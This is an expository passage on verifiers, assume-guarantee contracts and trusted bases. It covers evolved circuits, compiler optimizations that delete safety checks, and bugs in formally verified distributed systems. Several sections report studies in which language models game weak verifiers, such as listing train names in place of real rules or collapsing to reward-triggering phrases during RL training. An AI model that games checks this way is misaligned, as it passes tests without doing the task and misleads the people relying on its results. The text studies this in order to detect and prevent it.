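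Mathematical searches have similar loopholes. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit verifiers that checked only separate points when a condition, such as a function being positive, had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the verifier checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function −sin²(10πx) passes because it equals 0 at each of those points, but halfway between them it falls to −1. The verifier has established only that the function is not negative at eleven points, which is a weaker guarantee than the mathematicians wanted. Georgiev and colleagues also found that the system exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models used in the evaluation and tended towards trivial solutions.

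*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where the shortcut is easy to recognize. A model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and must write a logical rule that distinguishes them, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier checks only that the rule gives the right direction for the trains in the task. An answer that lists the eastbound trains by name passes, although it can't classify any other train.

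To detect such answers, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars and checked each answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names doesn't. GPT-5 nano, a small model, gave answers that passed before the renaming and failed after it on 368 of 1,000 tasks, nearly all of them in the harder half. GPT-5 mini gave none at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort. Some of these answers were lists worded to look like rules, for example that a train goes east if it contains any of several named cars.

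None of the models that Helff and colleagues classed as trained without verifier rewards took this shortcut, but they had to guess how OpenAI's models were trained. Their training experiment is stronger evidence, because it compared two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in the verifier used in training. With the original verifier, the reward kept rising after about step 250, but the reward under renaming leveled off. By step 500 the two were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. When the verifier applied the renaming during training, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covers one model and one kind of puzzle, so it shows that a weak guarantee can produce such shortcuts, but not how common they are elsewhere.

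### When the assumption is too weak

The server from the earlier proof guarantees at most one reply per request as long as at most 4 requests are outstanding. Suppose a search rewrites the server, and the verifier runs each candidate with test clients that never have more than 2 requests outstanding. A candidate with a two-slot buffer answers all of these requests correctly, so it scores as well as one with four slots. If the score also rewards using less memory, the search will prefer the two-slot candidate.

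When this server runs with the original client, the client sends requests 1 to 4 before the server has answered any. Request 3 overwrites request 1, and request 4 overwrites request 2. The server reads four entries in rotation and answers requests 3, 4, 3 and 4. The client counts four replies, so its counter returns to 0, although requests 1 and 2 are still unanswered. It may then send four more, which makes six outstanding. The client's guarantee to keep at most 4 requests outstanding therefore also fails, even though nobody changed the client.

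The mistake was to give the new server the old server's contract, which assumes at most 4 outstanding requests, when the new server needs at most 2. A proof checker would have caught this, because the second premise of the circular rule requires the server to keep its promise with 4 requests outstanding, which can't be proved for a two-slot buffer. But a proof can reveal this kind of dependence only if its model of the environment includes whatever the artifact depends on.

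### A circuit that depended on its chip

Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit that depended on things no ordinary model of a digital circuit includes. The experiment, described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997), used a chip with a 64 × 64 array of cells whose functions and connections software can change. The circuit had to distinguish square waves of 1 and 10 kilohertz by holding its output at a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It could use only a 10 × 10 corner of the chip and had no clock or other timing component. Each cell passes on a signal within a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the 1-kilohertz wave lasts a thousandth of a second, and many people thought the task impossible.

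A configuration of the corner has 1,800 bits. The search started with 50 random configurations, loaded each onto the real chip, and measured its average output voltage while the tones played. It then combined and mutated the better ones to produce the next 50. The best circuit worked perfectly after about 4,100 generations, and the whole run of 5,000 took two to three weeks.

Circuits that merely connected the input to the output earned a little credit, because the measurement responded slightly differently to the two tones. Thompson had to adjust the scoring by hand to keep the search from getting stuck on them.

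To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed the outputs of as many as possible without affecting the circuit's behavior, which left 32 cells. Some of these had no connection through which they could influence the output, yet fixing one of them severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suggested that such cells acted on their neighbors through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. A circuit diagram shows neither, so an engineer who used the diagram to remove the unconnected cells would have degraded the circuit.

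The circuit also depended on its temperature and its position on the chip. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C that had occurred during the search. The output for the faster tone became unsteady at 43 °C, above that range, and the output for the slower tone became unsteady at 23.5 °C, below it. When Thompson loaded the configuration onto a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

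These dependences were limited. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new position, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. At the original temperature, the circuit also classified tones not used during its evolution, giving a steady output for tones above 4.5 kHz and the opposite output for tones below 1.6 kHz.

Thompson saw the unconstrained search as an advantage and thought it reasonable to claim that the circuit used much less silicon than a human design would. Engineers make design manageable by dividing a system into parts they can understand separately and restricting how the parts interact. Assume-guarantee reasoning depends on those restrictions. The search didn't have to obey them, and part of the circuit's efficiency came from interactions that a contract for a digital cell treats as nonexistent.

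### Compilers that delete safety checks

A compiler's optimizer searches for faster code among all the versions that the rules of the language permit, and it can choose one that the programmer didn't know was permitted. The compiler itself is not an optimized artifact in the sense used so far, because people design it.

The C standard leaves some operations undefined, such as adding to a pointer (a memory address) until it exceeds the largest possible address. Different processors handle such cases differently, and requiring one result everywhere would slow programs down. A C compiler may therefore assume that a program never performs these operations. Under this assumption, the compiler's contract guarantees that the compiled program behaves like the source code.

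*Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2013) describes how compilers use this assumption to remove safety checks. In one example, before a program writes `len` bytes starting at the address `buf`, it checks that `buf + len` doesn't go past the end of the available memory. A very large `len` can defeat this check by making the sum wrap round to a small address, so a second check stops the program if `buf + len` is less than `buf`. The sum can be less than `buf` only if the addition overflows. Because that overflow is undefined, the compiler may assume it never happens, so it deletes the second check. An attacker who supplies a huge `len` can then write outside the buffer.

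In a similar case, Linux kernel code read a value through a pointer before checking whether the pointer was null, meaning that it pointed to nothing. Because reading through a null pointer is undefined, the compiler concluded that the pointer could not be null and removed the check. Reading before checking was a minor bug, but without the check, attackers could use it to take over the system.

In both cases the compiled program needs more from its environment than the source code appears to. The programmer wrote code meant to handle any length, but the compiled version is safe only for lengths that don't cause an overflow. Deleting the checks is legal under the C standard, so the compiler has met its own contract. Wang and colleagues point out that both examples contain mistakes under a strict reading of the standard, but that the mistakes are subtle and take detailed knowledge of the standard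 to spot. Hoare's 1969 rule that a proof must list any overflow behavior it depends on would have exposed the first mistake.

As optimizers improved, they used the permission more. Wang and colleagues tested compilers on six such checks. The 2001 version of gcc, a widely used compiler, deleted one, and the 2013 version deleted five. Most deletions happened at the optimization level normally used for released software, so tests on an unoptimized build could pass while the released program was unsafe. Their tool for finding such code uncovered 160 bugs that developers confirmed and fixed. Wang and colleagues estimated that 40% of the 8,575 packages with C or C++ code in one version of Debian, a Linux distribution, contained such code.

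### When random errors do little harm

Several studies of reinforcement learning have found that a flaw in a verifier doesn't always ruin what a search produces, although the selection argument may suggest otherwise. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 374 short Python exercises. They reversed every test result in a random share of the groups of answers, so that passes became failures and failures became passes. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the trained model scored within 1 percentage point of one trained on correct results. At 30% it lost about 2 points, and at 40% and above it did much worse. Each setting had few runs, so the uncertainty is wider than these differences, and the true loss at 20% could be as large as 2.9 points.

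The model still learned because reversals push it in the wrong direction less often than correct results push it in the right one. If 20% of groups are reversed, the average push is still in the right direction, at 60% of its normal strength. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a more general condition, which is that a model can learn from a verifier that accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Training is faster when the difference between the two acceptance rates is larger, and more computation doesn't help if the difference is zero or negative. For the same difference, accepting wrong answers tended to do more damage than rejecting right ones.

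A verifier's random errors are relatively harmless in training because no candidate can cause them. A program that benefits from one error is no more likely to benefit from the next, so the errors average out over many updates. They don't average out when a search has to choose one artifact. Suppose 10 of 10,000 candidates are correct, and a verifier accepts all of those but also accepts 1% of the wrong ones at random. It then accepts about 110 candidates, of which about 100 are wrong. Running the verifier again on the accepted candidates would remove nearly all the wrong ones if its errors changed between runs, but a test suite with a missing case accepts the same wrong program every time.

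Plesner and colleagues note that their experiments with random errors don't cover persistent blind spots of this kind. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested them by making a verifier consistently misjudge answers with a particular feature. Depending on the feature, training slowed, plateaued, or collapsed. Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe the results in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. When the verifier rewarded any wrong answer that contained the word "python", the trained model solved 0.6% of the arithmetic tasks, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct verifier. When the verifier rewarded wrong answers that began with "Certainly", the model stopped improving at 64.3%. The damage depended on how common the feature was in the model's answers before training, multiplied by how much reward it added. How common a loophole was and how far it raised the score also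 determined the results in the table above.

Gupta and Joshi found the same pattern across the other studies they surveyed. Random errors mostly slow learning, though they can lower the final result when the amount of training is fixed. Errors that a model can learn to trigger may cause a collapse even if they are rare at first. In one study, a language model used as the verifier tended to accept answers that began like reasoning, and by the end 94% of the trained model's answers consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

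### When the errors are natural

Most of these experiments used errors that the researchers had planted. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested errors that already existed in a widely used test suite, and registered its main hypotheses and measurements before data collection. The tasks were 250 short Python exercises from the collection that Plesner and colleagues also used. Zhang rewarded one group of models for passing the original tests, about 3 per exercise, and the other for passing a newer set of about 105 per exercise, and kept everything else the same. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times under each condition, for 400 steps, and repeated the experiment with two other small models.

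The models trained on the original tests received 8.37 percentage points more reward than the others, but did 0.20 points worse on new exercises. Zhang could rule out, with 95% confidence, a difference above 0.75 points, which is within the 1.5 points Zhang had set before the experiment as the largest harmless difference.

The original tests had accepted many wrong programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs from the main model that the newer tests rejected, and judged 48% of them to be wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. The rest were rejected for other reasons, such as a newer test that rejected correct code. The share judged wrong started at 69% and fell as Zhang refined the rules for excluding faulty tests.

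Rewarding wrong programs did little damage, apparently because training never made them more common. The share of rewarded programs that failed the newer tests was near its final level within the first few steps, and it stayed flat or declined. The models already produced the same kinds of wrong output before any training. When right and wrong programs for an exercise both passed the original tests, they earned the same reward, so the reward did not favor the wrong ones. This is the case in the last column of the table, where the loophole doesn't affect the score.

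In Helff and colleagues' puzzles, listing the eastbound trains is much easier than finding a rule for them, so on hard puzzles the shortcut earned a reward more often than an attempt at a real rule did. But in Zhang's experiment, a wrong program was usually a mistake, no easier to produce than a right one. The length of training may also matter. Helff and colleagues' gap appeared only around step 250, in a model about five times as large as Zhang's. Zhang found no growth when some runs continued for twice as long, but makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

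The result also concerns a trained model's average ability, which matters less to someone who needs one reliable component. When Zhang sampled programs from the untrained models, 15% of those that passed the original tests failed the newer ones. A user who takes any program that passes the original tests runs a risk of this size, whether or not training on those tests harms the model.

### Measuring the flaw before the search

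If a flaw's effect depends on whether it raises the scores of worse candidates, it should be possible to check for this before the search begins. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, did so in a setting where they could calculate the correct score exactly. A small program allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. A language model then has to explain the decision by naming the features that caused it. Because there are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, they could work out which features actually caused each decision.

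They then weakened the scoring in several ways and measured how often each weakened verifier scored the worse of two explanations higher. One version, which checked only that the named features were enough to determine the decision and didn't penalize irrelevant ones, did so 21% of the time. After training against this version, a model with 4 billion parameters named about eight features even where only three mattered. Its score from the weakened verifier reached 0.94, while its correct score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the correct score instead raised that score to 0.87.

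Another verifier, which couldn't distinguish between closely related features, picked the worse explanation only 3% to 5% of the time, and training against it did no clear harm. A verifier that checked only whether the explanation gave the right decision picked the worse explanation half the time, no better than chance. The model didn't exploit this flaw, however. Nearly all its answers already gave the right decision and earned full reward, so 137 of the 150 training steps had no differences in reward to learn from.

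Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that they can predict the kind of outcome from this measurement, a short trial run, and whether the verifier scores too high or too low. When they repeated the experiment with other models and software, the same kinds of outcome recurred, but the size of the damage differed.

Their method needs a way to identify the worse of two candidates, and this is hardest when the assumption is too weak. The server with the two-slot buffer gives its test clients no wrong answers, so adding more clients of the same kind would not lower its score. To rank it below the four-slot server, the verifier would need a test client that sends at least three requests without waiting for a reply, and whoever wrote the tests would have to suspect that the number of outstanding requests mattered.

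## Can a contract be recovered from an artifact that came without one?

A server's code determines how many outstanding requests it can handle. If the server has finitely many states, an algorithm can compute this limit from a model of the server's behavior alone, even when nobody suspects that the limit matters. The algorithm requires no explanation of why the server works, so it can be used whether an engineer or a search produced the server.

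### The weakest assumption

*Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, 2002) takes a component M and a safety property P and computes the *weakest assumption* A, the least restrictive condition on M's environment that ensures P holds. An environment E satisfies A exactly when E and M running together satisfy P. The quotient in the algebra of contracts solves a similar problem, but it requires a contract for the existing component, whereas this computation works from the component itself.

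In their example, a component called the writer takes a lock, updates a shared variable and releases the lock. The environment may update the same variable, and P is the property that the two never do so at the same time. Only one of them can hold the lock, but nothing forces the environment to take it before updating. The computation has three steps:

1. Combine the writer with a monitor that enters an error state when P is violated, and hide the writer's own actions, because the environment can't control them.
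2. Treat a state as an error if the writer could reach the error state from it by its own actions alone. If the environment starts an update without the lock, the writer can still take the lock and start updating too. The environment has therefore made its mistake as soon as it starts.
3. If the same sequence of environment actions sometimes leads to an error and sometimes doesn't, treat it as an error. Then delete the error state. The remaining diagram is the assumption.

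For the writer, the resulting assumption is that the environment may update the variable only while it holds the lock. The assumption doesn't restrict sequences that can't occur, such as the environment releasing a lock it doesn't hold.

The computation can also end without producing an assumption. This happens when the error state is unreachable, so the component is safe in every environment, or when the starting state turns out to be an error, so no environment can make the component safe.

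In the worst case, the third step takes time exponential in the number of states. Giannakopoulou and colleagues saw little sign of this when they analyzed software that carries out plans on K9, an experimental Mars rover at NASA. One component, combined with its locks and the property, had 426 states, and its assumption had 12. They had expected the assumption to require other components to hold the lock whenever they use a certain variable, but it was slightly weaker. If a component holds the lock, writes one value and then reads back a different one, the assumption lets it do anything afterwards, because no other component could have changed the value.

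### Learning the limit of the two-slot server

The direct computation gives no result if it runs out of memory partway. In *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification*, Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003) instead build the assumption through a series of proposals. They use L*, an algorithm by Angluin that Rivest and Schapire later improved. L* reconstructs an unknown set of sequences from answers to two kinds of question: whether a particular sequence is in the set, and whether a proposed state diagram describes the whole set. When a diagram is wrong, L* also needs a sequence that shows the error.

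Here the set contains the sequences of interactions that never lead the component to violate P. A model checker answers questions about single sequences by running them on the component. It judges a proposed assumption by the two premises of the non-circular rule:

- **The component satisfies P under the proposed assumption.** If this fails, the proposal is too weak, and the failing run goes back to L*.
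- **The rest of the system satisfies the proposed assumption.** If this holds too, the proof is complete. If it fails, the model checker replays the failing sequence on the component. A violation of P means that the system has a real fault. Otherwise the proposal was too strict, and L* loosens it.

A good example is the server that lost two of its four buffer slots because its test clients never had more than two requests outstanding. Let P be the property that the server never overwrites an unanswered request, and let the visible actions be requests and replies.

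L* first proposes an assumption that allows everything. The model checker refutes it with three requests in a row, the third of which overwrites the first. L* now has to find out which histories the assumption must distinguish, and it does so by testing what can safely follow each one:

| Requests so far, with no replies | No more requests | One more | Two more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | safe | safe | safe |
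| 1 | safe | safe | overwrites |
| 2 | safe | overwrites | overwrites |
| 3 | overwrites | overwrites | overwrites |

L* adds the last column first. This separates one request from an empty history, but the second proposal still allows everything, and the same three requests refute it. L* then adds the "one more" column, which separates two requests from one. All four rows now differ, so the third proposal has four states, and the state for three requests is forbidden. Two requests followed by a reply give the same results as one request, so each reply moves the diagram back one state. The proposal therefore allows at most 2 outstanding requests, and the server satisfies P under it.

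The original client keeps up to 4 requests outstanding, so it can send three in a row, which violates the second premise. When the model checker replays this sequence on the server, the server overwrites request 1. The algorithm reports that the pair is faulty without anyone having to write a test client that sends three requests.

A client limited to 2 would normally pass, but suppose its counter can fall to −1 when it receives a reply with no request outstanding. It could then send three requests, so it would fail the second premise. The replay shows no violation, because this server never sends such a reply. L* adds a fifth state that allows anything after such a reply, which gives the weakest assumption, and both premises now hold. L* makes at most n − 1 wrong proposals when the weakest assumption has n states. The limit here was therefore four, and L* made three.

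The answer depends on the choice of P. Suppose P were instead "the server never answers a request twice". After three requests, the two-slot server answers request 3, then request 2, then request 3 again. The third reply now violates P, so the weakest assumption would let the client send all three requests as long as it refused that reply. A real client can't refuse a message the server has already sent. Giannakopoulou and colleagues warn about such assumptions, for example one that requires the environment to hold a lock forever, and treat them as a sign that something is wrong with the component.

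### What recovery costs

Cobleigh and colleagues tried the learning method on two components of the K9 software. Checking both together covered 3,630 states and took 0.535 seconds. The learning method needed four proposals, and its largest check covered 464 states, about an eighth as many. But it took 8.639 seconds, 16 times as long, because it ran many checks. It found that the property did not hold. Giannakopoulou and colleagues had reported a year earlier that the design satisfied the assumption for what appears to be the same property, so the two models of the software probably differed.

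Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008), in *Breaking up is hard to do*, tested more systematically whether decomposition makes larger systems checkable. For a set of example systems and properties, they tried every way of dividing each system into two parts. A system of ten modules has 511 such divisions. They learned the assumptions automatically, used two different verifiers, and made the systems larger by adding more copies of repeated tasks. Assume-guarantee reasoning could handle a larger system than a check of the whole in only a few cases, and then only a few sizes larger. They call the results discouraging. Trying every division favored decomposition, since an engineer who has to choose one in advance may not choose the best.

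*Learning to divide and conquer*, the 2008 follow-up by Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, describes the earlier results more favorably. It reports that Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke checked four properties of a model gas station and nine of Chiron, a system for building user interfaces, and that learning outperformed checking the whole system for most of them, often with single-state assumptions. Both accounts could be right, because a method can need fewer resources at a given size without being able to handle much larger systems.

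Păsăreanu and colleagues deliberately chose some properties on which learning had done badly. They also made learning more efficient by limiting the actions an assumption can include. Their method starts with a few of the actions the components share and adds others only when a counterexample shows they matter. For three users competing for resources on a Mars Exploration Rover, the original method had reached an assumption of 377 states when it hit the limit of 30 minutes or 1 gigabyte of memory. The new version finished in 12 seconds with at most 8 states.

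The improved method still rarely beat a check of the whole system. This table gives the largest version of each example, with the system divided into all its modules (Chiron's "artists" are the modules that it notifies of events):

| Example | Learning | Whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Gas station, 5 customers | 5.3 MB, 47 s | 6.3 MB, 0.8 s |
| Chiron, first property, 5 artists | 7.8 MB, 6.6 s | 13.4 MB, 1.2 s |
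| Chiron, second property, 5 artists | did not finish | 15.7 MB, 1.5 s |
| Rover resources, 6 users | 47 MB, 92 s | ran out of memory |

The whole-system check was faster than learning at 15 of the 16 sizes compared and failed to finish at the other. Learning used less memory at 7 sizes, so it was worth using mainly when memory was about to run out.

These costs matter less if the aim is to obtain a contract. A check of the whole system gives a yes or no for one client and one server, but the learned condition "at most 2 outstanding" also applies to clients that nobody has written yet. L* can even learn the weakest assumption without a client, but it then needs another way to decide when a proposed assumption is too strict. Cobleigh and colleagues suggest using a standard method for generating test sequences to do this. *Assume-Guarantee Testing*, by Blundell, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu,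 uses a related approach to test components before assembly. It automatically splits a requirement on the whole system into requirements on its components.

Designing the descriptions by hand isn't easy either. In *You assume, we guarantee*, Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) found that success on large problems depended critically on building suitable simplified versions of the components.

### Systems of any size

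Learning with L* needs a finite number of states, but engineers often want a proof that covers any number of participants. Such proofs usually rely on an inductive invariant, which can be large because every step the whole system can take has to preserve it. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Dardik and Kang, 2025) finds a separate invariant for each component, which only that component's steps have to preserve.

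The running example is a simplified protocol for committing a transaction across several databases. Each database starts by working on the transaction. It may report to a coordinator that it is prepared, or abort on its own while still working. The coordinator can send commit messages only after every database has reported that it is prepared. Otherwise it can send abort messages. The protocol must ensure that no database commits while another aborts.

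We can divide the proof by letting the databases assume two things about the coordinator: it sends no commit until all of them are prepared, and it never sends both commits and aborts. A suitable invariant is then "a database that has reported being prepared is no longer working, and has aborted only if the coordinator told it to". When the first commit arrives, every database is prepared and the coordinator has sent no aborts, so none has aborted. None can abort later either, because none is still working and the coordinator will send no aborts.

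The coordinator discharges the assumption with an invariant: "if I have sent a commit, my recorded decision is 'commit' and my list of prepared databases is complete; if I have sent an abort, my recorded decision is 'abort'". This invariant does not refer to the databases' internal states. Together, such invariants form an inductive invariant for the whole system.

The method complements existing tools, which can search for each local invariant. Dardik and Kang applied it to the two-phase commit protocol and to an industrial protocol used at MongoDB. They report evidence that it can find invariants more efficiently than a search over the whole system. No existing automatic method could handle the MongoDB protocol, but theirs found an invariant for it semi-automatically. For an artifact without a contract, the division into parts is also useful because the local invariants and contracts describe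 what each part contributes to safety.

### When nobody can define the correct output

All these methods start from a component whose behavior a model can describe. A neural network that estimates distance from camera images is much harder to describe, and so is its correct output. No one can write a formula for the set of pixel arrays that show a car 20 meters away.

The weakest-assumption computation can avoid this problem if the camera and its network count as the environment, and the rest of the vehicle as the component. Suppose a vehicle starts 2 or 3 meters from an obstacle. The network reports "near" or "far" once a second. The vehicle moves forward a meter after "far" and stays where it is after "near". P is the property that the vehicle never reaches the obstacle. The weakest assumption that guarantees P is that the network reports "near" whenever the distance is 1 meter. Any report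 is acceptable at 2 or 3 meters. The computation doesn't depend on what an obstacle looks like.

The result shows which mistakes matter, but someone still has to show that the assumption holds. Giannakopoulou and colleagues suggested using computed assumptions as monitors that raise a warning when the environment violates them. A monitor in this vehicle couldn't check the assumption because it has no access to the true distance. It could check an assumption about the reports alone, but that assumption would have to be stricter. Since the vehicle may have started at 2 meters, it would have to limit the network to one "far" report. If the vehicle had started at 3 meters, two "far" reports would be harmless, but the monitor would raise a false alarm. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove more generally that when an assumption can mention fewer actions, the weakest assumption can only stay the same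 or become stricter.

### Contracts with probabilities

If no proof can cover the network, tests may still show that it meets its contract most of the time. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, present a tool that combines such test results with formal proofs and with guarantees from manufacturers. Their main example is an emergency braking system with three distance sensors:

- A radar whose maker guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough.
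- A laser whose maker guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain, snow or similar obstruction in the air.
- A camera with a neural network, which comes with no guarantee.

The system uses the median of the radar, laser and camera readings. When the radar and laser are both within half a meter of the true distance, the median is too, whatever the camera reports. For example, if the true distance is 30 meters and the readings are 29.6, 30.3 and 80, the median is 30.3. So a proof covers all situations in which the radar and laser makers' conditions both hold, and engineers can use all their tests on the remaining situations.

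Suppose 30% of situations fall outside those conditions, and engineers have time for 1,000 simulated tests. If none fails, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate in the tested situations is at most about 0.3%. If the tests cover all situations, that bound applies to the whole system. If the tests cover only the 30% outside the conditions, the overall bound is 30% of 0.3%, or about 0.09%, because the proof covers the rest. Vin and colleagues report the same kind of gain for their braking system and for a drone, where dividing the analysis gave stronger guarantees than testing the whole system with the same computing budget.

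Bounds for different components also have to be combined. The simplest sound way is to add the maximum failure rates. If the perception contract fails in at most 1% of runs and the brake contract in at most 0.5%, both hold in at least 98.5% of runs. The chances that the bounds are wrong add up too, so if each bound has 95% confidence, the chance that both are correct is at least 90%. This holds even if the failures are related, for instance because rain affects both the sensors and the brakes. But because these sums grow with each component, a system with many tested components needs very strong evidence for each one. Vin and colleagues prove rules for combining bounds as contracts are combined, and their tool records which evidence supports which guarantee.

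These percentages all assume a particular distribution of situations. A program in the language Scenic specifies how often each starting situation, such as narrow cars or heavy rain, occurs, and a simulator determines how it develops. If the difficult situations make up 60% of real driving instead of 30%, the bound in the example doubles to 0.18%. If real rain affects the camera differently from simulated rain, the tests give no bound for rainy roads. The distribution also depends on the vehicle, because what the vehicle does partly determines the next situation. A new controller that follows other cars more closely will change the scenes the camera records, so a bound measured with the old controller may not apply. Vin and colleagues also consider only runs of finite length.

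A search can also undermine the confidence level. Suppose it tries 100 independent networks that each fail in 0.5% of situations, and keeps any that passes all 1,000 tests. Each network has only a 0.7% chance of passing, but there is about a 49% chance that at least one will pass. The engineers would then report a failure rate of at most 0.3% when the true rate is 0.5%. The 95% confidence level holds only if they chose the network before seeing the test results.

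### Contracts in prose

Ordinary C code rarely comes with contracts, and its functions are usually too complicated for L*. Li and Song (2026), in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, have a language model write the contracts in structured prose. Their system, NLForge, looks for memory errors, such as using memory after the program has freed it. It analyzes each function after the functions it calls, so their summaries are already available.

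For example, suppose `discard(p)` frees the memory at address p. Its summary would record this effect and the requirement that the program has not already freed that memory. If another function calls `discard(p)` twice, the model can detect from the summary that the second call breaks the requirement, without reading the code of `discard`. If the function calls `discard(p)` once, the call meets the requirement only if the function's caller has not already freed the memory, so the requirement becomes part of the function's own contract. When functions call each other in a cycle, NLForge repeats the analysis if a summary has changed, up to a fixed number of times.

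Li and Song compared using summaries with giving the same models the whole program in one prompt, on a selection of C programs from a 2026 verification competition. Summaries substantially improved the results for several groups of programs, especially with smaller models, which have trouble reasoning over long inputs. But some groups remained difficult, and dividing programs into functions sometimes introduced new kinds of mistakes.

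These contracts are less rigorously checked than learned assumptions. When L* proposes a wrong assumption, a model checker refutes it, but in NLForge a language model both writes the summaries and judges whether the code satisfies them. If the summary of `discard` omits that it frees memory, every caller is analyzed using the wrong summary, and the contracts may still be consistent with one another. The summaries are useful for finding errors and as drafts of formal contracts, but passing NLForge's check doesn't prove that a function is safe.

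### Dependences that the model omits

A search that tests a lookup routine only on short, sorted arrays without duplicates doesn't establish which of these conditions the routine needs. Recovering the weakest assumption under which the routine is correct would show which ones it needs, but a computed assumption can contain only the actions and values in the model used to compute it.

Suppose an engineer modeled Thompson's evolved circuit as a network of digital cells, with the incoming tone and the output voltage as the visible actions. The weakest assumption could restrict the tone but not the temperature, because temperature isn't a visible action in the model. The unconnected cells would also have no effect on the model's output, although some of them affected the real circuit's output.

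L* doesn't strictly need a model, since it works from answers about sequences, and an experimenter could get those answers from the real chip. The answers would then include the effects of the unconnected cells. But the experiment would vary only the tone. If the laboratory stayed within the 10 °C range in which the circuit worked, every answer would be correct for that range, but the learned assumption would still contain no temperature limit. If the laboratory grew warmer partway through, the same tone might produce different outputs, and the experimenter could tell that the assumption was missing something but not what. To find a temperature limit, the experimenter would have to vary the temperature on purpose.

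## Where do proved systems fail?

An assumption computed from a model of a circuit can't mention temperature if the model leaves temperature out. Proofs about programs have similar gaps. The *trusted base* of a proof is everything the proof takes to be correct without proving it. In contract terms, it consists of the assumptions that no proof discharges. For a server with a machine-checked proof, it has five layers:

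- **The specification.** The proof shows that the code does what the specification requires. It can't show that the specification requires the right thing.
- **The joining code.** Proved code usually reaches the network and the disk through ordinary, unproved code, often called a shim. The proof assumes that the shim behaves as described.
- **The verification tools.** These include the proof checker and the scripts that run it and report its answer.
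- **The runtime.** The compiler, the libraries, the memory manager and the operating system all affect what the proved code does when it runs.
- **The hardware.** The processor has to execute instructions as its manual describes and, if the server handles secrets, must not leak them through timing, as Spectre showed that many processors do.

### Sixteen bugs in three proved systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each of these research systems keeps copies of data on several servers, and each has a machine-checked proof. The researchers read the code and ran it while a tool lost, duplicated and reordered network messages and made disk operations fail. They found 16 bugs:

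| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Joining code | 11 | A server can lose data if it crashes while saving a snapshot |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reports any program as verified if the prover crashes |
| Specification | 2 | A specification allows a server to carry out one request twice |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

One of the 11 bugs in the joining code was in how Verdi read requests from the network. Clients sent requests over TCP, which delivers bytes in order but may split them into pieces of any size. A 1,000-byte request might arrive as 600 bytes and then 400. The joining code read from the network once and treated whatever it received as a complete request. Decoding the first 600 bytes raised an error, which crashed the server. The fix is to collect bytes until the whole request has arrived.

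The joining code assumed that each read would return one complete request, which the operating system had never guaranteed. A proof covering both would have failed at this assumption, but the proof did not cover the operating system's behavior. In ordinary tests with short requests, a request might never have been split across reads.

Another crash happened inside code generated from the proof. When a server that had been offline rejoined the others, a function listed the entries the server had missed, calling itself once per entry. If the server had missed more than 500,000 requests, the function used up the memory available for nested calls. Any list the function returned was correct, but the proof didn't cover how much memory the function needed to produce it.

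The specification bug in the table was in IronFleet. Clients resend a request if they get no answer, so a server that doesn't recognize duplicates may add 2 to a counter when a client asked it to add 1. IronFleet's code recognized duplicates, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues turned the feature off by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about this and didn't count it as a bug, because their definition of correctness left duplicates to the application. A programmer who builds on IronFleet needs to know which definition the proof used.

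IronFleet's build tool read the verifier's report only as far as the error count, so it missed a later line that recorded a prover crash. The copy of the prover shipped with IronFleet did crash, because some of its libraries were for the wrong kind of machine. Together, these faults could allow a program that asserted a plain falsehood to pass verification.

The joining code, specifications and auxiliary tools were typically a few hundred lines, a tiny part of the trusted base. But Fonseca and colleagues did not search the operating system, the verifier's core or the hardware, so their count can't show that those layers are safer.

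### What the proofs prevented

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and looked for mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which the servers agree on their data. They found none, although such protocols are notoriously hard to implement. They counted 12 confirmed protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals directly, because the unproved systems have many more features and users.

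Verdi's proof covers its code for the Raft protocol, whereas most other Raft implementations have unproved code that follows a proved, published design. TW Lim (2026) of Antithesis, which sells software testing, reports that the company has found bugs in every Raft implementation it has tested.

The most serious bug described is in HashiCorp Raft, which several popular infrastructure tools use. Raft divides time into numbered terms, each with at most one leader, and its design assumes that a server handles one event at a time. But HashiCorp's programmers handled heartbeats, the short messages a leader sends to show that it is still running, on a separate thread. A heartbeat from a new leader could therefore change the term number while the old leader was recording a command. The old leader then labeled its command with the new leader's term, and different servers could end up with different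 commands at the same position in their logs. Owicki and Gries's method checks for this kind of interference, but a proof of the design couldn't reveal it, because in the design nothing runs at the same time as the main thread.

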